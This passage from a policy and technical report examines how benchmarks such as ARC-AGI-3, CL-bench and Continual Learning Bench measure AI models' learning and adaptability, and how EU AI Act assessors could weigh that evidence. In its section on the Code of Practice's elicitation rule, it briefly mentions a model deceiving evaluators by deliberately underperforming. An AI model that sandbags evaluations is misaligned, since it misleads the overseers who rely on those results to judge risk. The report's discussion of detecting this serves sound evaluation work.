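Task-specific instructions include anything added to the harness by someone who knew the tasks. To demonstrate an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In a more realistic case, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

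*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But the game with the 97.1% score isn't one of the three the researchers built the harness for, so the harness did carry over at least partly. The foundation also concludes that difficulty seeing the game grid didn't hold the model back. However, the Duke harness let the model run code on its record of past moves, which may have helped it read the grid, so *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* could still be right to blame perception.

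### A scale for human help

Evaluators need to record human hints separately, because a model can succeed at every task while a person does the hard parts. A simple scale for these hints could have five levels.

| Level | What a person does during the attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing after the start |
| 1 | Approves actions or restarts a crashed tool, without adding information about the task |
| 2 | Tells the model that something is wrong, but not what |
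| 3 | Gives a hint, such as a missing fact or a better approach |
| 4 | Does part of the task |

Evaluators record the highest level of help the model needed on each task. Suppose a model solves 18 of 40 tasks, 11 of them at level 0, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Its success rate is 45%, but its unaided success rate is 27.5%. A second model that solves 18 of the tasks at level 0 has the same overall success rate but is much more autonomous.

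The evaluator should decide in advance when help becomes available, for example after ten minutes without progress. Otherwise a sympathetic tester may help one model sooner than another. If a person refuses to approve an action, the model learns that the action was a mistake, so a refusal should count as level 2.

### The first two ARC benchmarks

The ARC series, which began in 2019 with Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, shows how much these settings matter over several years. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model had scored 97.5% by July 2026.

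ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but uses longer chains of rules. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning competition entry that year scored 24% and cost $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% sixteen months after the benchmark's release. The two scores are only roughly comparable because competition entries run under strict computing limits.

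Only some of these figures measure learning without retraining. The best 2024 result and the winning 2025 entry both used test-time training, which changes weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop" the main theme of that year. In such a loop, a system repeatedly improves a program for one task using feedback. Some of these loops are software around a commercial model, and others adjust the weights of a very small network. An assessor using the series as evidence under Annex XIII has to sort the results by whether any weights changed.

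### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The original prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that it should win and how to format its reply, but did not give the rules or describe what winning involved. The games avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. Later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones.

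The design tests autonomy and adaptability together. A model that would learn the rules quickly if given the goal can still fail because it never identifies the goal. To separate the two, an assessor could rerun the same games with the goal stated.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on first contact. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

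The score compares the number of actions the model takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

The baseline is the upper median count among the people who completed the level, or the third-lowest count if four or five did. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the score. A game's score is an average across its levels, weighted by level number, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

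Take a game with five levels and a baseline of 20 actions on each. A model completes the first four in 20, 40, 40 and 80 actions and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0, and its game score is

(1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0.25 + 4×0.0625 + 5×0) / 15 ≈ 0.17

So a model can complete four levels out of five and score 17%. Low scores on this benchmark don't necessarily mean that a model made no progress. The test also stops the model at five times the human count, at which point a completed level would earn only 4%.

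The baseline favors models in one respect. Participants received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for saving moves, so they may have taken more actions than they needed. The score also adds the actions spent exploring to those spent carrying out the solution, so a model that is slow to discover the rules but then finds very short routes can match a person who learned faster. The foundation estimates the fewest actions needed once a player knows the rules, and subtracting this from the total would measure learning more closely.

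### The 2026 results

| Model and date | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March (as rescored in April) | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI's, with two settings changed | Public | 38.3% |
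| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The two scores on the public games are OpenAI's own figures. The rest come from ARC Prize's testing, and even these aren't all strictly comparable. ARC Prize changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, according to a repost of its announcements, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt explicitly invited the model to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not re-test the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The prompt change is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, but it could account for small differences among the early scores.

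OpenAI disputed its July score on other grounds. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, which summarizes old material when the context fills up. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

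The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. The benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder, so it isn't clear which score was harder to achieve.

Chollet's reply to OpenAI, reported in the same article, offers a useful rule. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general API settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

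### What Astra's two scores support

By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two harnesses, neither of which explains the rules of the games. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model must choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the provider designed for its model. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

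The headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter without reasoning effort beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. If "none" really leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain at that level must come from how the adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize used both features together, so its results can't confirm this.

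The gap is too large to be chance. Each score comes from a single run on 55 games, so the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most about 6.5 percentage points if the games are independent.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different providers, because they all use the same interface. It measures both learning and note-taking skill, so a model may lose marks for not recording something it had already learned. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do when its provider's software manages the context. It is also good evidence of adaptation without retraining, because the weights stay fixed. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

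Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. TNW reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Neither of Astra's scores shows that it adapts well in general. ARC Prize itself says the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The games also contain no language, so they show little about whether a model can learn a job from a manual.

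Practice on similar games may also explain part of the rise, because the format has been public since a preview competition in July 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

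ARC Prize's *Results* lists later models at or near the top of the ARC-AGI-3 scale: Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, so an assessor should look that up before comparing these scores with either of Astra's. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. But ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes much among the leading models, and finding out which of them learns fastest will take harder or different tasks.

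### The Code's rule on elicitation

When providers that follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* choose a setup, Appendix 3.2 requires them to use elicitation techniques, which bring out what a model can do, that are at least state of the art. These techniques must minimize the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that it deceives the evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing below its ability. Examples include adjusting computing budgets, rate limits, harnesses and tools, as well as prompt engineering and fine-tuning.

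The appendix sets two minimum standards. Evaluators must match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers in the relevant risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group with good programmers, the test should include the kind of harness such a group could build. Evaluators must also match the context in which the model is expected to be used, including equivalent harnesses and tools. This context includes products the provider plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models unless the provider can rule out a similar use of its own model.

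OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A risk assessment of Astra that relied only on the Standard harness would therefore probably not meet Appendix 3.2. An assessment that relied only on the Provider Adapter might not meet it either, if likely misusers could add code tools or a better harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. The figure is self-reported and presumably comes from the public games, so it isn't directly comparable with the official 30.16%. It is still a reason to try other harnesses before concluding that a model can't learn something.

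Strong elicitation can make a result harder to check. Appendix 3.1 calls for reproducible evaluations, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. An assessor who needs to know whether a model worked out a rule or found an answer in a leftover file may have to ask the provider for access to that reasoning. Appendix 3.4 supports such a request, since it says evaluators should be able to see chains of thought where appropriate. It also calls for enough computing for long runs and re-runs, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

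Public reports often leave the evaluation setup unclear. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' disclosures with Appendix 3.2 for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic gave details for particular cyber and biological evaluations, including tools, token limits and revised prompts. OpenAI said it used custom training, harnesses and prompting where relevant, but didn't specify which evaluations used which. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts and time limits for some tests. The Institute found no mention of any of this for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

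### Keeping fine-tuned results apart

Fine-tuning is a legitimate way to elicit a dangerous capability, but a fine-tuned model's score isn't evidence of what the original weights can learn. The assessor should treat the fine-tuned model as a separate version, record what it was trained on and how much, and run the whole test on both versions, including the condition with an irrelevant manual.

In the invented test with 40 manuals, the original model scored 12% with the irrelevant manual and 45% with the right one. Suppose a version fine-tuned on similar tasks rises from 50% to 60%. Its final score is higher, but it gains only 10 points from the right manual instead of 33, because fine-tuning has already taught it much of what is in the manual. Reporting only the 60% would make the effect of retraining look like learning during use.

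The purpose of the fine-tuning matters too. Evaluators sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. This training changes the weights but doesn't teach the model the test tasks. If the weights then stay fixed during the test, the model's learning gain is still evidence of how well it adapts without further training. The report should therefore state whether the weights changed before the test, whether they changed during it, and why.

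### Reporting a minimal and a strong setting

An assessor should run the same tasks in at least two settings.

| Setting | Minimal | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Only those the task requires | Those that users or relevant misusers could realistically connect |
| Context management | The same simple method for every model | The best general method available for each model, including the provider's own |
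| Memory between tasks | Cleared after each task | Kept where a product would keep it, with the task order recorded |
| Computing budget | The same moderate limit for every model | Raised until scores level off, or as far as funds allow |
| Tries | One | Several, with the first-try score also reported |
| Instructions in the harness | Output format only | General advice, written without knowledge of the test tasks |
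| Human help | Level 0 | Level 0 for the main score, with other levels reported separately |

The minimal setting is easy to repeat and allows comparison between models from different providers or years. It would also suit the lighter checks that providers run between full assessments and that the Code exempts from Appendix 3. The strong setting gives a better estimate of what the model could do with a skilled user, which matters most for risk. It needs its own control condition, because a richer harness may already contain some of the information the model is supposed to learn.

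If the two scores are close, the conclusion depends little on the harness. If they are far apart, as Astra's were, the assessor should change one setting at a time to find which one matters. A gain from preserving the model's own reasoning suggests that the minimal setting understated the model's ability to learn. A gain from instructions written by someone who knew the tasks reflects that person's knowledge more than the model's ability.

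## What tests of learning from documents, feedback and experience have found

People at work learn much of what they need from manuals, corrections and recent experience with similar tasks, unlike players of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers have built separate tests for these kinds of learning. Most of the published scores are far lower than Astra's on the games, but most also come from older models.

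### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it in Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which tests how well a model translates between Kalamang and English with reference material in its context. *Cartridges* (2025) lists this material as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. The test's designers also prepared extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens from the book.

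The original study scored translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

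The models seem to have learned Kalamang largely from the book's translated examples, much as GPT-3 learned its letter puzzles from pairs of inputs and answers. The book contains over 1,000 such examples as well as explanations of the grammar, and *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the two separately. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English, and neither change was significant. (The scale was chrF++, which also counts matching words.) Removing the examples lowered the score by up to 8 points. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a model can learn a language from an explanation of its grammar.

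Results for other languages are more mixed. *Back to School* (2024) tested translation with different combinations of a word list, example sentences and a grammar. For Chokwe, the example sentences raised the score from 23.5 to 28.1, but adding the grammar lowered it to 26.5. For Gitksan, the word list and sentences raised the score from 14.3 to 25.2, and the grammar made no significant difference. For Chuvash, the word list and sentences left the score slightly below its baseline of 24.0, but adding the grammar raised it to 26.6. For Guarani and Ilokano, where the baseline was already above 40, every combination lowered the score, which suggests that added material can hurt performance when a model already knows much of what it needs.

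These results all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may use explanations better. The dispute still matters for test design, because a single score for "learning from a manual" may not show which part of the manual helped the model.

### Rules and facts from long documents

CL-bench, the collection of invented and altered documents that Dou and colleagues released in February 2026, depends more on explanations. For example, a model might have to write instructions for a drone system from its technical manual. Dou and colleagues ran ten leading models three times on each of the 1,899 tasks. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The tasks are almost impossible without the documents, so nearly all of a typical score comes from what the model learned from them.

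A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its yes-or-no criteria, which number 16.6 on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve about 42% of tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that GPT-5.1, with medium reasoning effort, met 76% of the criteria but solved 22.55% of the tasks. A model may therefore have learned something from the documents even in tasks it failed.

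GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by missing a single criterion. In about three-quarters of them, that criterion was a rule about what a valid answer must contain. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events, and a long document says that the log must include a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that spots the gap but leaves out the warning fails the task.

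The same researchers then had GPT-5.1 list the document's rules before answering, check its draft against the list and fix any violations. This raised its solving rate to 28.14%, and two other models made similar gains. None of twelve other methods, including better document search and general self-correction, gained more than a point over plain prompting. GPT-5.1 could evidently find most of the rules when told to look for them, so part of its low score was due to poor elicitation. An assessor who used only the plain prompt would have underestimated what the model could learn.

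Scores also vary widely with the kind of material. Every model solved more than 29% of tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved under 15% of tasks with invented mathematical systems. In the hardest category, which required models to work out laws from experimental data or to reason inside a simulated environment, they solved about 11.8% on average. All the models for which Dou and colleagues report results by input length did worse as the input grew.

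GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of tasks, over 5 percentage points less than the older GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of causal chains or broke rules stated in the document. GPT-5.1 graded every answer, including its own, which could have biased the results, but two other models and people who checked a sample of 100 answers each agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time.

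A later version of the test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses messier material. Its 405 tasks are based on group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behaviour. In April 2026, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. A later summary, besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, lists GPT-5.5 as the top scorer among twelve models, at 22.2%. This is a secondary source, so the figure needs checking against the benchmark's leaderboard.

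*CLBench-V* adds images. The best overall score on its 3,443 test items was 0.2847, and the model that was best at acquiring new knowledge was not the best at applying new information. This distinction is useful to assessors because a model might acquire the information in a manual and still apply it badly.

All the models tested came out before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The scores show where models had trouble in late 2025 and early 2026, but they are poor evidence of what the leading models can't do now.

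### Tasks that arrive one after another

A model can also learn from its own attempts if it keeps some record of them. StreamBench (2024), an early test of this with language models, turned existing datasets into streams of questions and told the model only whether each answer was right. Saving correct answers as examples for later questions improved performance, while saving incorrect ones made it worse. LifelongAgentBench (2025) tested agents on related tasks in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Replaying earlier successes to the agent had only limited benefit, partly because much of this material was irrelevant and used up the context.

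*Evo-Memory* (2025) rearranges existing datasets into streams of tasks. The tasks include both single questions and jobs with many steps, and the agent must update its memory after each one.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, argue against building a test of learning by chaining existing benchmark questions. Those questions are meant to be independent, so a capable model can do well on a stream of them without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues also criticize LifelongAgentBench for organizing its tasks around predefined skills, such as particular database operations, because models may already have those skills.

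Their own benchmark (abbreviated CL-Bench, but unrelated to the one by Dou and colleagues) has six series of related problems, each with a hidden structure. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the model has learned becomes false. Other series involve fixing bugs in one codebase, forecasting sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. The benchmark has 301 problems in total, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page.

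Each system attempts the problems with its memory kept from one problem to the next, and again with a fresh start on each problem. The difference in score is its gain, which Asawa and colleagues normalize against the highest possible score. The table shows the normalized gain for the three models they tested with more than one kind of memory, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Model | Whole history kept in context | Notes written by the model | Other systems |
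|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code: 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0: 20.2% ± 5.9; ACE: 8.6% ± 2.5; Codex: 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | None tested |

Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that summarize their history when it grows too long.

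Every system in the table had a positive average gain, so remembering earlier problems helped overall. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory software, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. Mem0 matched the plain history on gain, and written notes did a little better than it with Gemini, though within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, ACE did much worse than the plain history, at more than three times the cost. The test may also favour the plain history because each series has at most 120 problems. An agent that works for months will produce far more history than fits in its context and will have to select from it.

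Memory was harmful in some situations. Some agents kept using an early, wrong assumption about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Others generalized from a coincidence or kept relying on facts that a change had made obsolete. To study this, Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change, before the model had any feedback on the new version. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on that problem. Most of their advantage came from repeated exposure to the same version of a task.

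The gains were also uneven across the six series. Sonnet 4.6, the top system, improved clearly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, but hardly at all in poker, the codebase or a series of medical studies. In the radio series, the model should keep reporting transmitters as present even when they fall silent for long periods. An agent that keeps a list of everything it has seen will do well there, so the gain may reflect good record-keeping more than the discovery of a rule. In the medical series, misleading correlations apparently threw off every system. Experts had judged the hidden structure learnable, but no human baseline has yet been published to show whether people actually learn it.

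The larger models did not always learn more. With the whole history in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact figures need some caution, because Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the same twelve systems has some numbers that differ from the paper's. The leaderboard puts Opus 4.7 almost level with Sonnet 4.6 on total reward, while the paper puts it far behind. Both show Sonnet 4.6 gaining more than Opus 4.7.

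### Instructions written by people and by models

Tests of stored skills measure whether written instructions help an agent do a job. Instructions written by experts mostly help on SkillsBench, where Zhang and Long put the average gain at 18.7 percentage points, but the benefit depends a lot on which tasks the evaluators choose.

Models seem to be worse at writing such instructions for themselves. The first release of SkillsBench, in February 2026, tested models with instructions written by experts and with instructions the models wrote themselves before starting. Expert instructions raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, but the models' own instructions brought no benefit on average. This may be because a model that writes instructions before trying the task can only write down what it already knows.

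Instructions written after some experience can help. In Continual Learning Bench, such notes produced gains of between 7.8% and 18.2% over a fresh start. It is still uncertain whether they help as much as an expert's, since that benchmark had no expert-written notes for comparison. SkillLearnBench, which *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) describes, has a more suitable design because it tests methods for generating skills on families of tasks with several instances each. An evaluator can therefore check whether a skill written for one instance works on another.

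*SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that almost all the evidence comes from tests in which someone has picked the right skill for the task and the agent has no memory of earlier work. In practice, an agent has to choose from the installed skills and may already remember something useful. The proposed benchmark compares agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill or a library to choose from, each with and without memory and with four harnesses. The paper's first version describes the design but has no results. Until there are results, a gain measured with hand-picked skills is probably best treated as the gain under favourable conditions.

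SkillsBench scores from different versions may not be comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* notes that version 1.1 has 87 tasks, only 79 of which were in the 86-task snapshot used for an earlier system, and that some of those 79 have changed.

### Why long tasks are a different measure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes what is probably the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, tests the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, meaning it had about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person a little over five hours.

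The horizon is good evidence of autonomy, because the model has to complete many steps without a person's help. It is much weaker evidence of learning, because there is no comparison run in which the model can't learn, and many of the steps may be familiar. Converting a large program to a newer version of its programming language might take a person days and require no rule that the model hasn't encountered in training. The plim rule is new to the model, though it takes only a few seconds to work out. Long tasks probably do involve some learning, such as finding out how an unfamiliar codebase is organized, but the horizon doesn't measure this separately from the model's other abilities.

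The measure has also become less reliable for the most capable models. In March 2026, a METR correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Assessors should therefore give little weight to differences between models above that point.

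### How much of the Code's list common benchmarks cover

The tests so far are specialized, and a provider's report may well rely on more familiar ones. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how far six familiar benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions, mostly from MMLU and from BBQ, a test of social bias. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with any listed items it might test.

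Only 169 questions, or under 0.1%, received the label for adaptively learning new tasks. Of these, 135 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Five questions received the label for autonomy, and none received the labels for evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. Over 100,000 questions received the label for a tendency to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact.

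The researchers compared the model's labels with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement on capabilities was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this average is almost no test of the adaptive learning label, because the sample would have contained only about two such questions if the label is as rare as the model found. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower than 169, though it would still be a tiny share.

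The choice of benchmarks matters more than labelling errors. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, and their six benchmarks do not include MTOB or any of the ARC series. Their MMLU total of 115,700 also appears to include the dataset's roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions, since the test itself has only about 14,000. The percentages therefore don't represent shares of the tests developers actually run. Their list of capabilities has 13 entries, one fewer than the list in the final Code.

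Even so, a benchmark made of separate questions, each with a fixed answer and no feedback, can test little beyond what the model already knows and can reason out. Adding another 100,000 such questions would not help much. A provider that reports only benchmarks of this kind has given almost no evidence about adaptability, item 6 of the Code's list, however good its scores are.

### Whether the results agree

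The headline scores for learning from documents and from experience look similar, but this is a coincidence of scale, as the next table shows.

| What the model learns from | Test | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written documents | CL-bench | 28.1% (GPT-5.1, with rule-checking) | Tasks on which the answer met every criterion |
| Everyday records | CL-bench Life | 22.2% (GPT-5.5) | Tasks solved |
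| Earlier problems in a series | Continual Learning Bench | 25.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Share of the possible improvement over a fresh start |
| Expert instructions | SkillsBench | 18.7 points (average) | Rise in the pass rate |
| Trial and error in games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Levels completed and actions used, compared with people |

The tests also have too few models in common to calculate reliably how closely their scores agree. The small overlap suggests only loose agreement. Google's Pro models did poorly on both CL-bench and Continual Learning Bench, although the two tests used different versions of those models. On both tests, a model expected to be stronger sometimes scored lower than an older or cheaper one from the same company. An assessor should therefore be reluctant to predict a model's result on one kind of learning from its result on another.

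Findings are more consistent on what makes learning easier. Models do best when the material states a rule explicitly or provides worked examples, as with CL-bench's regulations and MTOB's sentence pairs. They also benefit from reusing simple facts from earlier work, such as where a database stores prices. They do worse when requirements are scattered through a long document or when something they learned earlier stops being true.

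The results conflict on whether models can discover a rule that nobody has stated. Models did badly at this in CL-bench's experimental and simulated tasks, and no system managed it in the medical series of Continual Learning Bench. But Astra did very well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which test almost nothing else. This may be because Astra is a newer and better model, or because a player can choose what to try next, whereas a model with a fixed set of data cannot. Filbry and colleagues' protein worlds give the second explanation some support, because reasoning models did well there when they could choose their own experiments. But those models also knew what form the answer would take, which makes the problem easier. Running Astra on the CL-bench tasks with experimental data would help to decide between the two explanations. If it scored badly, its success in the games would probably be due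 in large part to being able to experiment.

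## How the Commission could weigh the evidence when it classifies a model

Tests of learning produce scores with margins of error, but the Commission has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to classify a model as having systemic risk. The AI Act has fairly detailed rules on how that decision starts and how a provider can contest it, but almost none on how much weight to give a result about adaptability.

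### Notification, designation and reassessment

Article 52 sets out the procedure, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces it in the Act's original wording. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact capabilities condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, developers can tell before training ends that a model will pass the compute threshold, because they allocate computing power well in advance.

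When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects the argument if the provider doesn't substantiate it sufficiently. A low learning gain would be weak evidence on its own, because a model may already be able to attack a network without learning anything new.

The other route is designation under Annex XIII, which the Commission can start on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. Article 52 doesn't expressly let the provider argue its case before this kind of designation, but the general right to be heard in EU law probably does. The provider can request a reassessment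 six months after the decision at the earliest, and only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Rerunning the same learning test with more tasks might not count as a new reason. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it probably would count as a new reason if the leading models were now found to learn far better than the designated model.

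The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Article 52 doesn't require the list to include reasons, so an assessor would need the designation decision itself to find out whether it relied on point (e), the criterion that mentions adaptability. The Commission may also adopt delegated acts that specify and update the Annex XIII criteria. For example, it could define a "distinct" task or ask for results obtained with fixed weights, without waiting for Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

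### Powers to request information and run tests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

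*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, contains the detailed rules for such evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can request access to the model through an API, as well as access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

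Several of these powers would help with a test of learning. Evaluators with access to the weights could confirm that the weights do not change during the test. The Commission can ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, which would let evaluators delete stored notes between tasks. Employee-level access might include the hidden reasoning that ARC Prize could not see when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of its access, which would make private test tasks less likely to end up in the provider's next training run.

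The AI Office may need outside help to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to choose evaluators, since the people with the most experience of testing advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them.

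Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to comment in writing on its preliminary findings. The draft had allowed as little as 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The regulation does not extend this safeguard to designation.

### Measuring learning with ADeLe

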